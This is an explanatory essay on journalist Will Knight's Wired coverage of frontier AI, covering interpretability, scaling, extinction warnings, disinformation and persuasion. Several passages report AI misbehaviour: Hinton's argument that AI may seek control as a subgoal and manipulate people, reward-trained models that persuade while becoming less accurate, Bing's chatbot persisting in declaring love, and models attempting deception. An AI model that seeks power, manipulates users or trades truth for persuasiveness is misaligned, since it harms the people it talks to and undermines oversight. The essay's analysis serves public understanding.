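# Will Knight's Wired reporting on frontier AI labs and AI risk

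## Who Will Knight is and what he covers

Will Knight is a senior writer at *Wired*, the American technology magazine, where he has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since late 2019. Much of his coverage concerns the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People inside these companies have predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is close, and some of them have warned that AI could kill everyone. Knight has reported closely on such claims but has not been fully convinced by them. In 2023 he doubted that bigger models alone would reach human level, thought that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more immediate harms, and said that much of the activity around regulation felt like theatre.

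After college, Knight joined the technology team of *New Scientist*, a British weekly. In a 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, he remembered AI at that time as a bit of a backwater. The field was in one of its "winters", periods when money and interest dry up. A textbook he bought then had one small chapter on neural networks, the technique behind almost everything he writes about now. The AI that did work was unglamorous, such as the statistical filters that had begun to sort spam from real email. Knight also talked to the people who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and interviewed Kasparov himself.

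In 2008 he moved to *MIT Technology Review*, where he became senior editor for AI. The ten latest stories on the magazine's *Will Knight* page date from 31 July to 21 October 2019. Four of them deal with fake news or deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos made with AI. Others cover a program that learned chess by reading about it, Toyota's robot helpers, and bionic shorts for hikers. The last of the ten is about how easily an adversary could fool military AI.

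### "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI"

The article from those years most relevant to his later work appeared in April 2017. In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, Knight (2017) argued that the makers of the most advanced AI systems could not explain how those systems reached their results, and that this should delay the systems' use.

The trouble comes from how deep learning works. Engineers train a neural network instead of writing rules. The network consists of many layers of simple connected units, and its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) start with arbitrary values. Engineers show the network an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. After many rounds, the network may recognise a face or translate a sentence, but what it has learned is stored in millions of numbers, hardly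 any of which a person can interpret. If a deep network turns down a loan, an engineer can't point to the rule responsible, as they could with an older kind of program.

One of Knight's examples was an experimental car from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose engineers had trained a network on recordings of people driving. If such a car braked for no visible reason, its makers might never find out why. Slashdot's *The Dark Secret At the Heart of AI* quotes a passage in which Knight called failures inevitable and said the difficulty of predicting them was one reason the car was still experimental.

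The other example was Deep Patient, a program that a research group at the Mount Sinai hospital in New York built in 2015 by applying deep learning to the hospital's patient records, without telling it what to look for. According to the hospital's summary, headed *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*, the program found patterns that seemed to show when people were on the way to a wide range of illnesses, including liver cancer and schizophrenia. Joel Dudley, who led the team, told Knight that other methods were pretty good at this but Deep Patient was "just way better". The schizophrenia results puzzled him because physicians find the disorder notoriously hard to predict. Big Medium's *the dark secret at the heart of ai* quotes Knight as adding that Dudley still did not know how the program did it, and that a doctor would ideally want the program's reasons before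 acting on its forecast.

Mathematical models were already helping to decide who got parole, a loan or a job. Someone with access to those models could in principle work out how they reached their results. Knight worried that this might no longer be possible as banks, employers and the military moved to deep learning. Tommi Jaakkola, a professor at MIT, told him that the problem was already relevant and would become much more so.

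A Slashdot user objected that nobody really understands natural intelligence either. Knight had anticipated this. He granted that people cannot always explain their own thinking but said they have ways of gauging one another and deciding whom to trust, and he asked whether those would work with machines that make decisions differently from humans. That seems a fair answer, though a limited one. A patient trusts a surgeon partly because of the surgeon's track record and partly because surgeons tend to fail in familiar ways. Deep Patient could build a track record too, but it might fail in ways no doctor had seen before.

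Knight's argument was both a forecast and a warning. He wrote that deep learning would not transform whole industries, "or shouldn't", until its creators could understand it better. The forecast was wrong, since companies went ahead and hundreds of millions of people started using the results. The warning is harder to dismiss. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported on a new essay that disputes the warning's premise, arguing that AI models are not indecipherable black boxes and that researchers can map precisely how they "think". But Knight's test was whether a system's makers can tell beforehand when it will go wrong. Even if the essay is right, a map helps with that only if somebody can use it to predict failures.

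### The beat at *Wired*

Knight has written a newsletter at *Wired* alongside his articles. VCSheet's *Will Knight*, an entry in a directory of investors and reporters, lists the newsletter as Fast Forward and describes its subject as how AI and other emerging technologies will change people's lives. The newsletter was later renamed AI Lab.

Three years into Knight's job, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his specialism became a subject of wide public interest. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A good enough predictor can converse, write and produce computer code. Knight told the Carnegie Council that the past year had astonished everybody, because researchers had long assumed that this approach would not produce such abilities. Language models are also deep neural networks, with billions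 of parameters where earlier systems had millions, so everything he had written about inscrutable machines in 2017 applied to them.

A model trained only to predict text will continue a sentence whether or not the result is helpful. OpenAI therefore had people judge ChatGPT's answers and trained the model to give the kind they preferred. This is one method of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Knight saw a risk that the judges might reward an answer because it is convincing, and that a company could use the same procedure to make a model good at selling a product. He also wanted more detailed reporting on how models misbehave. Some researchers had published papers about models that try to deceive people, and he wanted to know whether that was a real problem or something engineers could easily fix.

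Knight gave his fullest description of his beat in the interview listed under 26 October 2023 on Carnegie Council's *Will Knight* page. He said he splits his time between fundamental advances in the technology and its most important effects, which he thinks usually come down to "the power of particular companies, international relations, and the rights of individuals". He compared AI to software itself, something that changes every industry it touches. He also thought understanding how the technology works was among the hardest parts of the job at the time.

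Knight's beat involves both explaining advances in AI and examining the power of the companies behind them, and these aims conflict somewhat. To explain an advance, a reporter needs the researchers who made it to talk, and most of them work for those companies. How much an outsider can check depends on what a company releases. Some publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so independent researchers can study how they work. Others, including OpenAI with the models behind ChatGPT, keep the parameters private and sell access. Knight said that such secrecy, from companies that claim to hold perhaps the most powerful technology in history, did not feel like science.

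### War and China

Knight began reporting on military AI because he was dissatisfied with other coverage of it. Much of that coverage had dealt with Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage and set off a staff protest at Google, one of its contractors. Knight found the Maven coverage knee-jerk and thought the question of AI in defence was less black and white. He spent a long time building contacts and settled on the US Navy because few others had looked there.

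*Wired* published the resulting feature, on autonomous naval systems, in 2023. The US Fifth Fleet had permission to try out new technology in the Gulf of Oman and was testing an idea called maritime awareness. Since a navy cannot keep a crewed warship everywhere, it can scatter cheap autonomous craft over a wide area to keep watch, and respond faster when they spot something.

Knight was unsure that military AI would matter as much as its supporters hoped. "It is not a slam dunk that it works or is useful at all", he told the interviewer Arthur Holland Michel, adding that often it is not. Many people in defence agreed with him. But he also thought the momentum was real and that AI, along with much cheaper autonomous machines, would change the makeup of armed forces. Many governments had become convinced of that because of the war in Ukraine. Cheap drones had upset expectations early in the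 war, and although the effect wore off, countries were investing in response.

Knight also noticed that parts of the Pentagon had a reason to publicize their AI efforts. If China believes that the United States is racing to adopt AI at sea, it may hesitate, whether or not the systems are any good. That motive may influence what officers tell reporters, including Knight, about such tests. Knight himself feared that the race would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, with each side deploying machines because the other seemed about to.

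His conclusion about reliability connects this work to the 2017 article. Machine-learning systems do not always behave predictably, he said, so nobody can simply put them into a critical situation and see what happens. Engineers have to build safeguards around them, and that kind of engineering is still new. He expected the United States to become very good at it. He was more worried about countries with fewer resources that would hurry to catch up. This was a hunch, and he disclaimed any expertise in military history, but the reasoning holds without it because an arms race rewards whoever deploys first, and testing is easy to cut.

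In October 2025 he extended the subject to language models in a feature on their use as weapons. The engineering problem is, if anything, worse there, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what a language model does, and its makers cannot list every possible wording in advance.

Knight has covered China since at least 2015, when he first went there to write about its growing skill in robotics. He wrote on Chineasy's *Will Knight* page, part of a site for learners of Chinese, that he had become determined to return with some of the language. Stanford HAI's *Will Knight* page, a short biography from the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists China's AI boom as one of his two main subjects at *MIT Technology Review*. In the summer of 2019 he wrote about a self-driving bicycle to show how far Chinese chip designers had come, and in July 2025 he reported for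 *Wired* from the AI summit in Shanghai. This background affects how he views the American AI debate, in which people often cite rivalry with China as a reason to move fast. In 2023 he said he found it alarming how hawkish Washington had become, and that the US government would not want to regulate AI much, partly because it hoped for economic and military advantage.

### A complaint about *Wired*

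In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, criticized *Wired*'s treatment of AI, comparing it with the magazine's enthusiastic early coverage of the internet. Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s founding editor, agreed that the magazine had lost its optimism.

Neither Mollick nor Kelly thinks AI is harmless. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported Mollick's view that month that apocalyptic talk was drowning out discussion of existing risks. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, had introduced Kelly in September as a man who refuses to believe in either heaven or hell.

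Their complaint was about the magazine, not Knight alone, and it fits him only loosely. Three years earlier, he had said much the same as Mollick about doomsday talk. He also told the Carnegie Council that a technology as general as these models was something to celebrate, that he felt lucky to watch it up close, and that he tried to stay optimistic. He was not optimistic about the companies, though, which seemed to him to be "just throwing things out there for the profit motive".

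## How near is human-level AI?

Knight was enthusiastic about language models but did not expect human-level AI soon. He told the Carnegie Council he had "a hunch" that researchers still had a lot to achieve first. He had begun to give his reasons in March 2023, in *Chatbots are supercharging search*, a podcast episode from the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit that teaches people how to judge news.

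### Knight's argument in 2023

Knight started from how the models work, saying in March that ChatGPT is "an algorithm that predicts the next word in a sentence", and so "there isn't real intelligence there". People see intelligence anyway because we assume the people we talk to have minds, and we extend that assumption to anything that talks well. His example was Eliza, an early MIT chatbot that imitated a therapist by rephrasing what people typed as questions. Its users knew it was a program and still told it private things. Knight thought something similar had happened to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist disturbed by a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot appeared to want its freedom. Knight said Roose's prompts had led the chatbot into a role, and it was only producing the sort of text a person in that role would write.

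Knight had also seen people misjudge earlier AI systems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-show winner Watson and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo each did one thing well, yet people had talked about Deep Blue as if it were "some giant brain". He pointed out that human intelligence is the only model anyone has to copy. Cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience, he said, show how little we know about it and how much of it language models lack. Researchers he respected had told him, for instance, that the models had no consistent sense of self and did not set their own goals.

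He then turned to scaling, which means improving a model by using more data, computing power and parameters. Many people in the field looked at recent progress and concluded that it would continue to human level and beyond. "I do not know if that really follows", Knight said. He said that even OpenAI had suggested that scaling alone might not improve performance much further, but that to some degree nobody knew.

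The argument from next-word prediction is weaker than it sounds, because prediction is the task that engineers set, and a network may have to learn a great deal to do it well. To correctly complete "347 + 586 =" and the same kind of sum for any other pair of numbers, a program needs a procedure equivalent to addition. Eliza is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but we can test what a program does regardless of the impression it makes. Deep Blue is also an imperfect precedent, since it could only play chess, while Knight himself described the new models as "general-seeming". Much of the argument therefore depends on scaling.

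Knight gave the case for scaling fairly. In his account, some of the AI winters began when language proved too difficult. Then companies increased the data and computing power and, "lo and behold", abilities appeared that few researchers had expected. Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, drew a much bolder conclusion in May 2022, writing "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He thought the remaining work was to make the models bigger, safer and more efficient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still making a version of this argument at Stanford in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he complained that researchers had been too confident about what scaling could not do, and called betting against it now "quite misguided".

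Both sides were arguing from experience. Knight had seen people overestimate one AI system after another, while believers in scaling had seen experts underestimate what the next larger model would do.

### Altman and the giant models

Some reporting, including his own, supported Knight's claim that even OpenAI had doubts about scaling. In April 2023 he covered an event at MIT under the headline "OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over". Altman said there that "the end of the era" of "giant, giant models" had come and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways".

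Other outlets took this as a judgment on scaling in general. VentureBeat, which credited *Wired* for the quotation, wrote that the era of unlimited data, computing and model size was ending. In *CEO of OpenAI Says Making Models Bigger Is Already Played Out*, Landymore compared adding parameters to adding more and more cylinders to a car engine.

But Altman was talking about parameter counts. He compared the race for more parameters to the 1990s and 2000s, when chip manufacturers competed on clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second. The Decoder's *Large language models* explains that clock speed now hardly matters to phone buyers, although phone chips are far more powerful than the processors of that time. The comparison suggests that parameter count would stop being a useful measure while progress continued. Altman even said that parameter counts might keep rising. *OpenAI's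 Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman wanted the focus to be on "rapidly increasing capability", and that he would be happy to get it from smaller models, or from several working together.

The distinction matters because a developer can scale up without adding parameters. The computing needed to train a model depends roughly on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown that a smaller model trained on more text could match larger ones, so a company might use ten times as much computing without increasing the parameter count. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Cohere, told VentureBeat that Altman's remark probably reflected a technical finding of the past year, "that we may have made models larger than necessary".

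The remark therefore supports only the claim that adding parameters had become a poor way to spend money. Knight's argument about human-level AI depended on a stronger claim, that more data and computing would bring little further improvement. Altman also had reasons to play down the importance of size. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million, and OpenAI had just declined, for the first time, to disclose how many parameters a new model had. Knight could have found better support in an interview that March, in which Altman called language models "part of the way" to AGI and said that other important ideas were still missing.

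### One hundred trillion parameters

Altman had been fending off questions about parameter counts since 2021, partly because of an earlier story by Knight. In August that year, Knight quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, in *Wired*: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." Feldman added that GPT-4 would not be ready for several years. That would have been more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

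Feldman was not a neutral source. On 24 August 2021 Cerebras (2021) announced hardware that could support models of over 120 trillion parameters. The company called this "brain-scale", because the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Its sales pitch was that in language models "insights scale directly with parameters". News that OpenAI was planning a brain-scale model would have been strong advertising for the hardware.

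The figure then lost its qualifications. A newsletter writer repeated it in September 2021 in an article that reached 100,000 views, and later apologized in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. The article's headline dropped Feldman's "about", and its text changed "several years" to "a few years". In *Rumor*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user inferred that superhuman intelligence might be only a few years away. Altman denied the number at an online meetup soon after the article appeared, but he had asked the audience not to share what he said. The writer did not publish a correction until April 2022.

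After ChatGPT came out, pictures of a small GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 went viral, and two Twitter posts drew five million views in total. Futurism reported that in January 2023 Altman called the claim "complete bullshit". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Semafor later put GPT-4 at one trillion parameters, a hundredth of Feldman's figure, but no other source confirmed Semafor's number either.

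Knight attributed the parameter count to Feldman, and he isn't responsible for what others did with it. Still, it was a supplier's second-hand claim about another company's unfinished product, and it gave people already inclined to extrapolate a very large number to extrapolate from. Readers took the count in 2021 as the promise of a leap in capability, and many took Altman's remark in 2023 as a sign that progress was stalling. Neither conclusion followed, because parameter counts are a poor measure of what a model can do.

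### Diminishing returns

In October 2025, Knight covered a more careful argument from MIT about the limits of scaling. MIT News quotes his summary that the biggest models "may soon offer diminishing returns compared to smaller models". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two hypothetical developers. One spends $1,000 on training each new model, while the other starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year.

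They compare the two by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a well-designed training run, loss depends on the amount of computing, C, roughly as follows:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, since human writing is never fully predictable. The other term shrinks slowly as computing grows, and a developer needs nearly 90 times as much computing to halve it.

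Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms multiply that by another 2.8. The frugal developer's effective computing therefore grows almost fourfold a year and the big spender's about fourteenfold. The big spender pulls ahead at first, but it has less left to gain as it approaches the floor, so the frugal developer starts to catch up. On these figures, the gap peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. By the tenth year it is below 0.1, even though the big spender is then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

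The real-world evidence was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that were cheap to run were catching up with the best on a standard test. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the data were inconclusive but leaned towards a steady or growing gap.

Even if the study is right, it barely supports Knight's doubt about human-level AI. Small models can catch up with large ones when both are very capable, and the frugal developer catches up partly because its own models keep improving. Also, loss measures how well a model imitates human text. The researchers say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a model for good results, or for training on model-generated text. Both can teach skills beyond imitation. A tiny difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability, because some skills, such as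 arithmetic, appear in only a small part of what people write.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, shows that whether small models catch up depends on what one measures. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so given enough time all models end up near the top. The length of task a model can finish has no such limit. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability e, and the steps are independent. Its chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)^n, so the longest task it will finish half the time has about 0.69/e steps. That is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, and about 690 at 0.1%. The rise in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like stagnation, but the model can now finish tasks ten times as long. Anyone who infers from diminishing returns that human-level AI is far off therefore has to specify which of these measures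 matters.

### What happened in 2026

Doubts about scaling were still common at the end of 2025. Gary Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that more and more major figures at NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference, had realized that "the jig is up". Developments in 2026 counted against this view.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models had predicted unseen text from the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is strong evidence against the idea that progress was running out. It is weaker evidence that scale alone is enough, because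 bigger training runs probably don't explain an acceleration that those laws didn't predict. Knight had said in 2023 that companies would have to "look at other things", and he may have been right on that narrower point. OpenAI wrote that AI itself might bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with what he said about next-word prediction. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. A LessWrong user, djbinder, estimated in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. One can still decline to call this "real intelligence", but then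 one can no longer infer much about what a machine will be unable to do from its lack of real intelligence.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious. Company leaders, whose claims Knight had treated with the most suspicion, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

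Knight never gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score his accuracy in the same way. Some of the extrapolation he complained about did prove wrong. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In 2026 even Altman was still saying that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that need a lot of judgment.

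Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the best remaining case for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. However, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect that how soon AI changes the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

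This explains why AI could improve so quickly at mathematics without settling the question of human-level AI. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try millions of times and learn from each success. Nobody can check a company's strategy or a piece of political advice that way, and the results may take years to appear. Much now depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. It has carried over further than Knight expected in 2023, but if it doesn't extend to judgment, his hunch that something important was missing will have been correct.

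## Extinction warnings and present harms

Some people who worried about AI in 2023 feared that it would wipe out humanity. Others thought this fear was drawing attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing. Knight was closer to the second group, although he did not dismiss the first.

### The warning and Hinton's reasons

On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, more than 100 professors of AI, and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

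The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the center wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because colleagues seem unworried, and the colleagues may be quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can end this silence by showing them that others share the fear.

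The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. The summary of WIRED's *Runaway AI Is an Extinction Risk, Experts Warn* describes a threat "on par with nuclear war or a pandemic", which goes further than the signers did. They agreed that the risk deserves priority, and an unlikely event can deserve priority if it is bad enough. The list of signers is good evidence that the worry was widespread among experts, but we have to look at their reasons to judge whether it is justified.

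Hinton's warnings are the best known. He helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize, and he left Google in May 2023, partly to speak freely. He told Lazarus, who interviewed him for *The Spectator*, that he had always more or less ignored the idea that AI might wipe out humanity but now saw "a significant chance of that". He changed his mind partly because PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me", he said. KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023) also lists this ability as one of two things that changed his mind.

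Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, adds, crediting *Wired*, that Hinton had made the joke up. A model could have memorized an explanation of an old joke from the web, but not of one that nobody had heard before. Still, one joke is a small sample, and understanding jokes doesn't make a machine dangerous. The episode showed Hinton that language models were further along than he had thought.

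Hinton made a separate argument for danger in a talk he gave days after leaving Google, which Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones, because many copies of a model can run on different machines and "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it". Because the copies have identical parameters, a thousand of them can each study a different set of documents, and engineers can combine the resulting changes and apply them to every copy. People's brains are wired differently, so someone who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it to another person slowly, in words.

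Hinton's sentence is true of training but misleading about everyday use. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while it talks to customers, so what one user tells it does not reach other users unless the company later trains on the conversation. Companies could choose to do this differently.

He then argued that such systems might try to take control. An AI that can set its own subgoals (steps towards whatever it is meant to achieve) would find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with nearly any task. Nobody would have to program it to want power. It also wouldn't need a body, because it would have read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" and could persuade people to act for it. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent.

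That figure is a personal judgement, and other experts' judgements differ widely. The argument shows how a catastrophe could happen, but gives little basis for estimating how often training would fail to prevent it. We can, however, test the inference from subgoals to control on systems far weaker than the ones Hinton fears, by checking whether they try to gain access that nobody gave them.

### Is the warning a distraction?

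One of Marx's two objections in *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI* (2024) is that Hinton has fallen for the "ELIZA effect", the habit of seeing a mind in a program that has none. The effect is named after ELIZA, the early chatbot that Knight also used as an example. Marx recounts that its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. On this view, language models only imitate understanding and are roughly what the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called "autocomplete on steroids".

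The other objection is that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. Marx lists harms to workers, environmental damage and the use of AI against marginalized people. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Marx that people like Hinton "would rather think about this imaginary sci-fi villain" than about their own part in present harms. Hinton had given her some reason to think so in May 2023, when CNN asked him about such concerns and he replied that they "weren't as existentially serious".

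These objections are independent. The first has become less convincing given what models have since done in mathematics, and even if it were correct, a program without understanding could still do damage. The second could be right even if Hinton is right about extinction.

Knight mostly agreed with those who thought extinction warnings distracted from present harms. He told the Carnegie Council in October 2023 that AI ethics had been "completely flipped upside down" within a year. People who had worked on bias and misinformation were "suddenly being pushed aside" by people who were talking to governments about superintelligence. The British government was about to hold an international summit focused largely on long-term danger. Knight feared that this would sideline problems that companies could be held accountable for.

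On extinction, he said nobody could disprove that AI would, for example, get hold of nuclear codes, and he called that "a worry for sure". But it bothered him that much of the discussion had become "a bit performative", and he wanted people who invoked existential risk to say what they meant by it.

Knight had been reporting on this debate for years. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites his *MIT Technology Review* article "Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger". The headline expressed the view of John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, whom Knight was reporting on, and Knight's own view in 2023 was milder.

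The Center for AI Safety denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and addressing the risk of extinction. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world had to deal with malicious use and misinformation while "also" confronting the threat to human existence. But a minister planning a single summit still has to choose what goes on the agenda.

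Researchers have tested the distraction claim on the general public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, and then asked how concerned they were about various dangers. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. These results seem to contradict the idea that warnings like Hinton's reduce public concern about present harms. The experiments could not show whether such warnings distract governments, which was Knight's main complaint, so they do not refute his example of the summit.

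Knight's point about accountability is better than his point about attention. If a company's product libels someone or unfairly rejects a loan application, the victim can complain and a court can award damages. Neither would be possible after extinction. This doesn't mean extinction deserves less effort, but the effort has to come beforehand, through testing and limits on what companies may release, and vague talk is a poor substitute for either.

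### Disinformation

In March 2023 Knight told the News Literacy Project that ChatGPT's illusion of intelligence was potentially one of its most concerning features, because it suggested a way to "automate, personalize and just ramp up disinformation". He expected Twitter bots that readers could hardly tell from people. OpenAI's restrictions on what ChatGPT would write did not reassure him, because governments could build models without them. Those governments might flood a subject with falsehoods, or only create "this kind of fog" in which nobody knew what to believe. He thought this was certain to happen and saw no obvious remedy beyond getting used to it.

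More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and *Wired* kept a database of known uses of AI in them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed all 78 cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024). They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Most of the other 39 could have been made cheaply without AI, by means such as ordinary editing software or a hired impersonator. They concluded that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand, because people accept falsehoods that suit them and a crude fake works as well as a polished one.

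This is evidence against the fear of deepfakes, but it is only partly relevant to Knight's prediction. He was worried about bots that nobody would notice, and the database would not include those. The argument about cost also applies less well to conversation. A campaign can hire a mimic to make one fake recording, but holding 10,000 ten-minute conversations would require either nearly 1,700 hours of people's time or a language model. The 2024 elections passed without the disaster that many people expected from fake videos, but the automated conversations Knight had in mind remained largely untested outside the laboratory.

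### Persuasion

Knight thought people were overlooking a less dramatic danger, that machines could influence them through conversation. He told the Carnegie Council that talking with another person can slightly shift your views, so similar conversations with machines should too, and that companies and governments both have positions they would like to promote. Engaging machine conversation, he said, "can definitely mess with people a lot". He gave the example of a version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that builds a good relationship with its owner and then talks them into buying something.

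The risk he saw in training ChatGPT on people's approval comes from the details of the method. Engineers first show raters two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

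If A scores one point higher than B, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. If A scores two points higher, they should choose it about 88% of the time. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

The procedure measures raters' approval, which depends on truth only as far as raters can recognise it. They can easily check the capital of Australia, but few could check an answer about the side effects of a rare drug, so a fluent, confident mistake may be rated above a correct answer full of qualifications. Training then makes the model more fluent and confident in general, whether or not it is right. This can happen without anyone intending it, but Knight had also warned that a company could deliberately use the procedure to sell a product.

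Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tried something close to that for politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025, reports three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. After the conversations, the researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group. They trained some of the models to persuade, partly with a reward model that predicted which of several possible replies would be most convincing. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

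Training of this kind made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a 51% improvement would turn a shift of 8 points on a 100-point scale into one of about 12. Tailoring the arguments to the individual and using a bigger model each added much less. Models became more persuasive by supplying a great deal of information. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

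Knight was therefore right about the mechanism. The same general procedure that made ChatGPT agreeable can make a model persuasive, but doing so also makes it less truthful. He was less right about personalization, which he mentioned repeatedly but turned out to matter little. Hinton's reference to Machiavelli also suggests more cunning than the researchers found. The models were more like a debater who produces statistics faster than anyone can check them.

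The experiments may overstate the effect in ordinary life, because participants had agreed to hold a political conversation and most voters would close the chat. But the effect may be stronger than the experiments found when the chatbot is one that somebody already consults every day about work, health and money, like Knight's Alexa. A brief experiment with strangers can't reproduce that daily use.

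### Models that misbehave

Knight was much less troubled by chatbots that seemed to have dark wishes of their own. Discussing Kevin Roose's February 2023 conversation with Bing's chatbot, Knight told the News Literacy Project that Roose "knew exactly how to provoke it", and he thought the result was not that disturbing to anyone who understood this.

The transcript mostly supports him. Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of us we hide, and a system that predicts text would naturally respond by describing hidden desires. But Roose also reported that the chatbot declared its love for him and kept returning to the subject after he tried to change it. Provocation explains why the behaviour began better than why it continued. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which suggests it could not simply remove the behaviour.

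In March 2023 Knight talked mainly about how people would misuse language models. By October he was focusing on how the models themselves misbehave, and asking whether their attempts at deception were a real problem or an easy one to fix.

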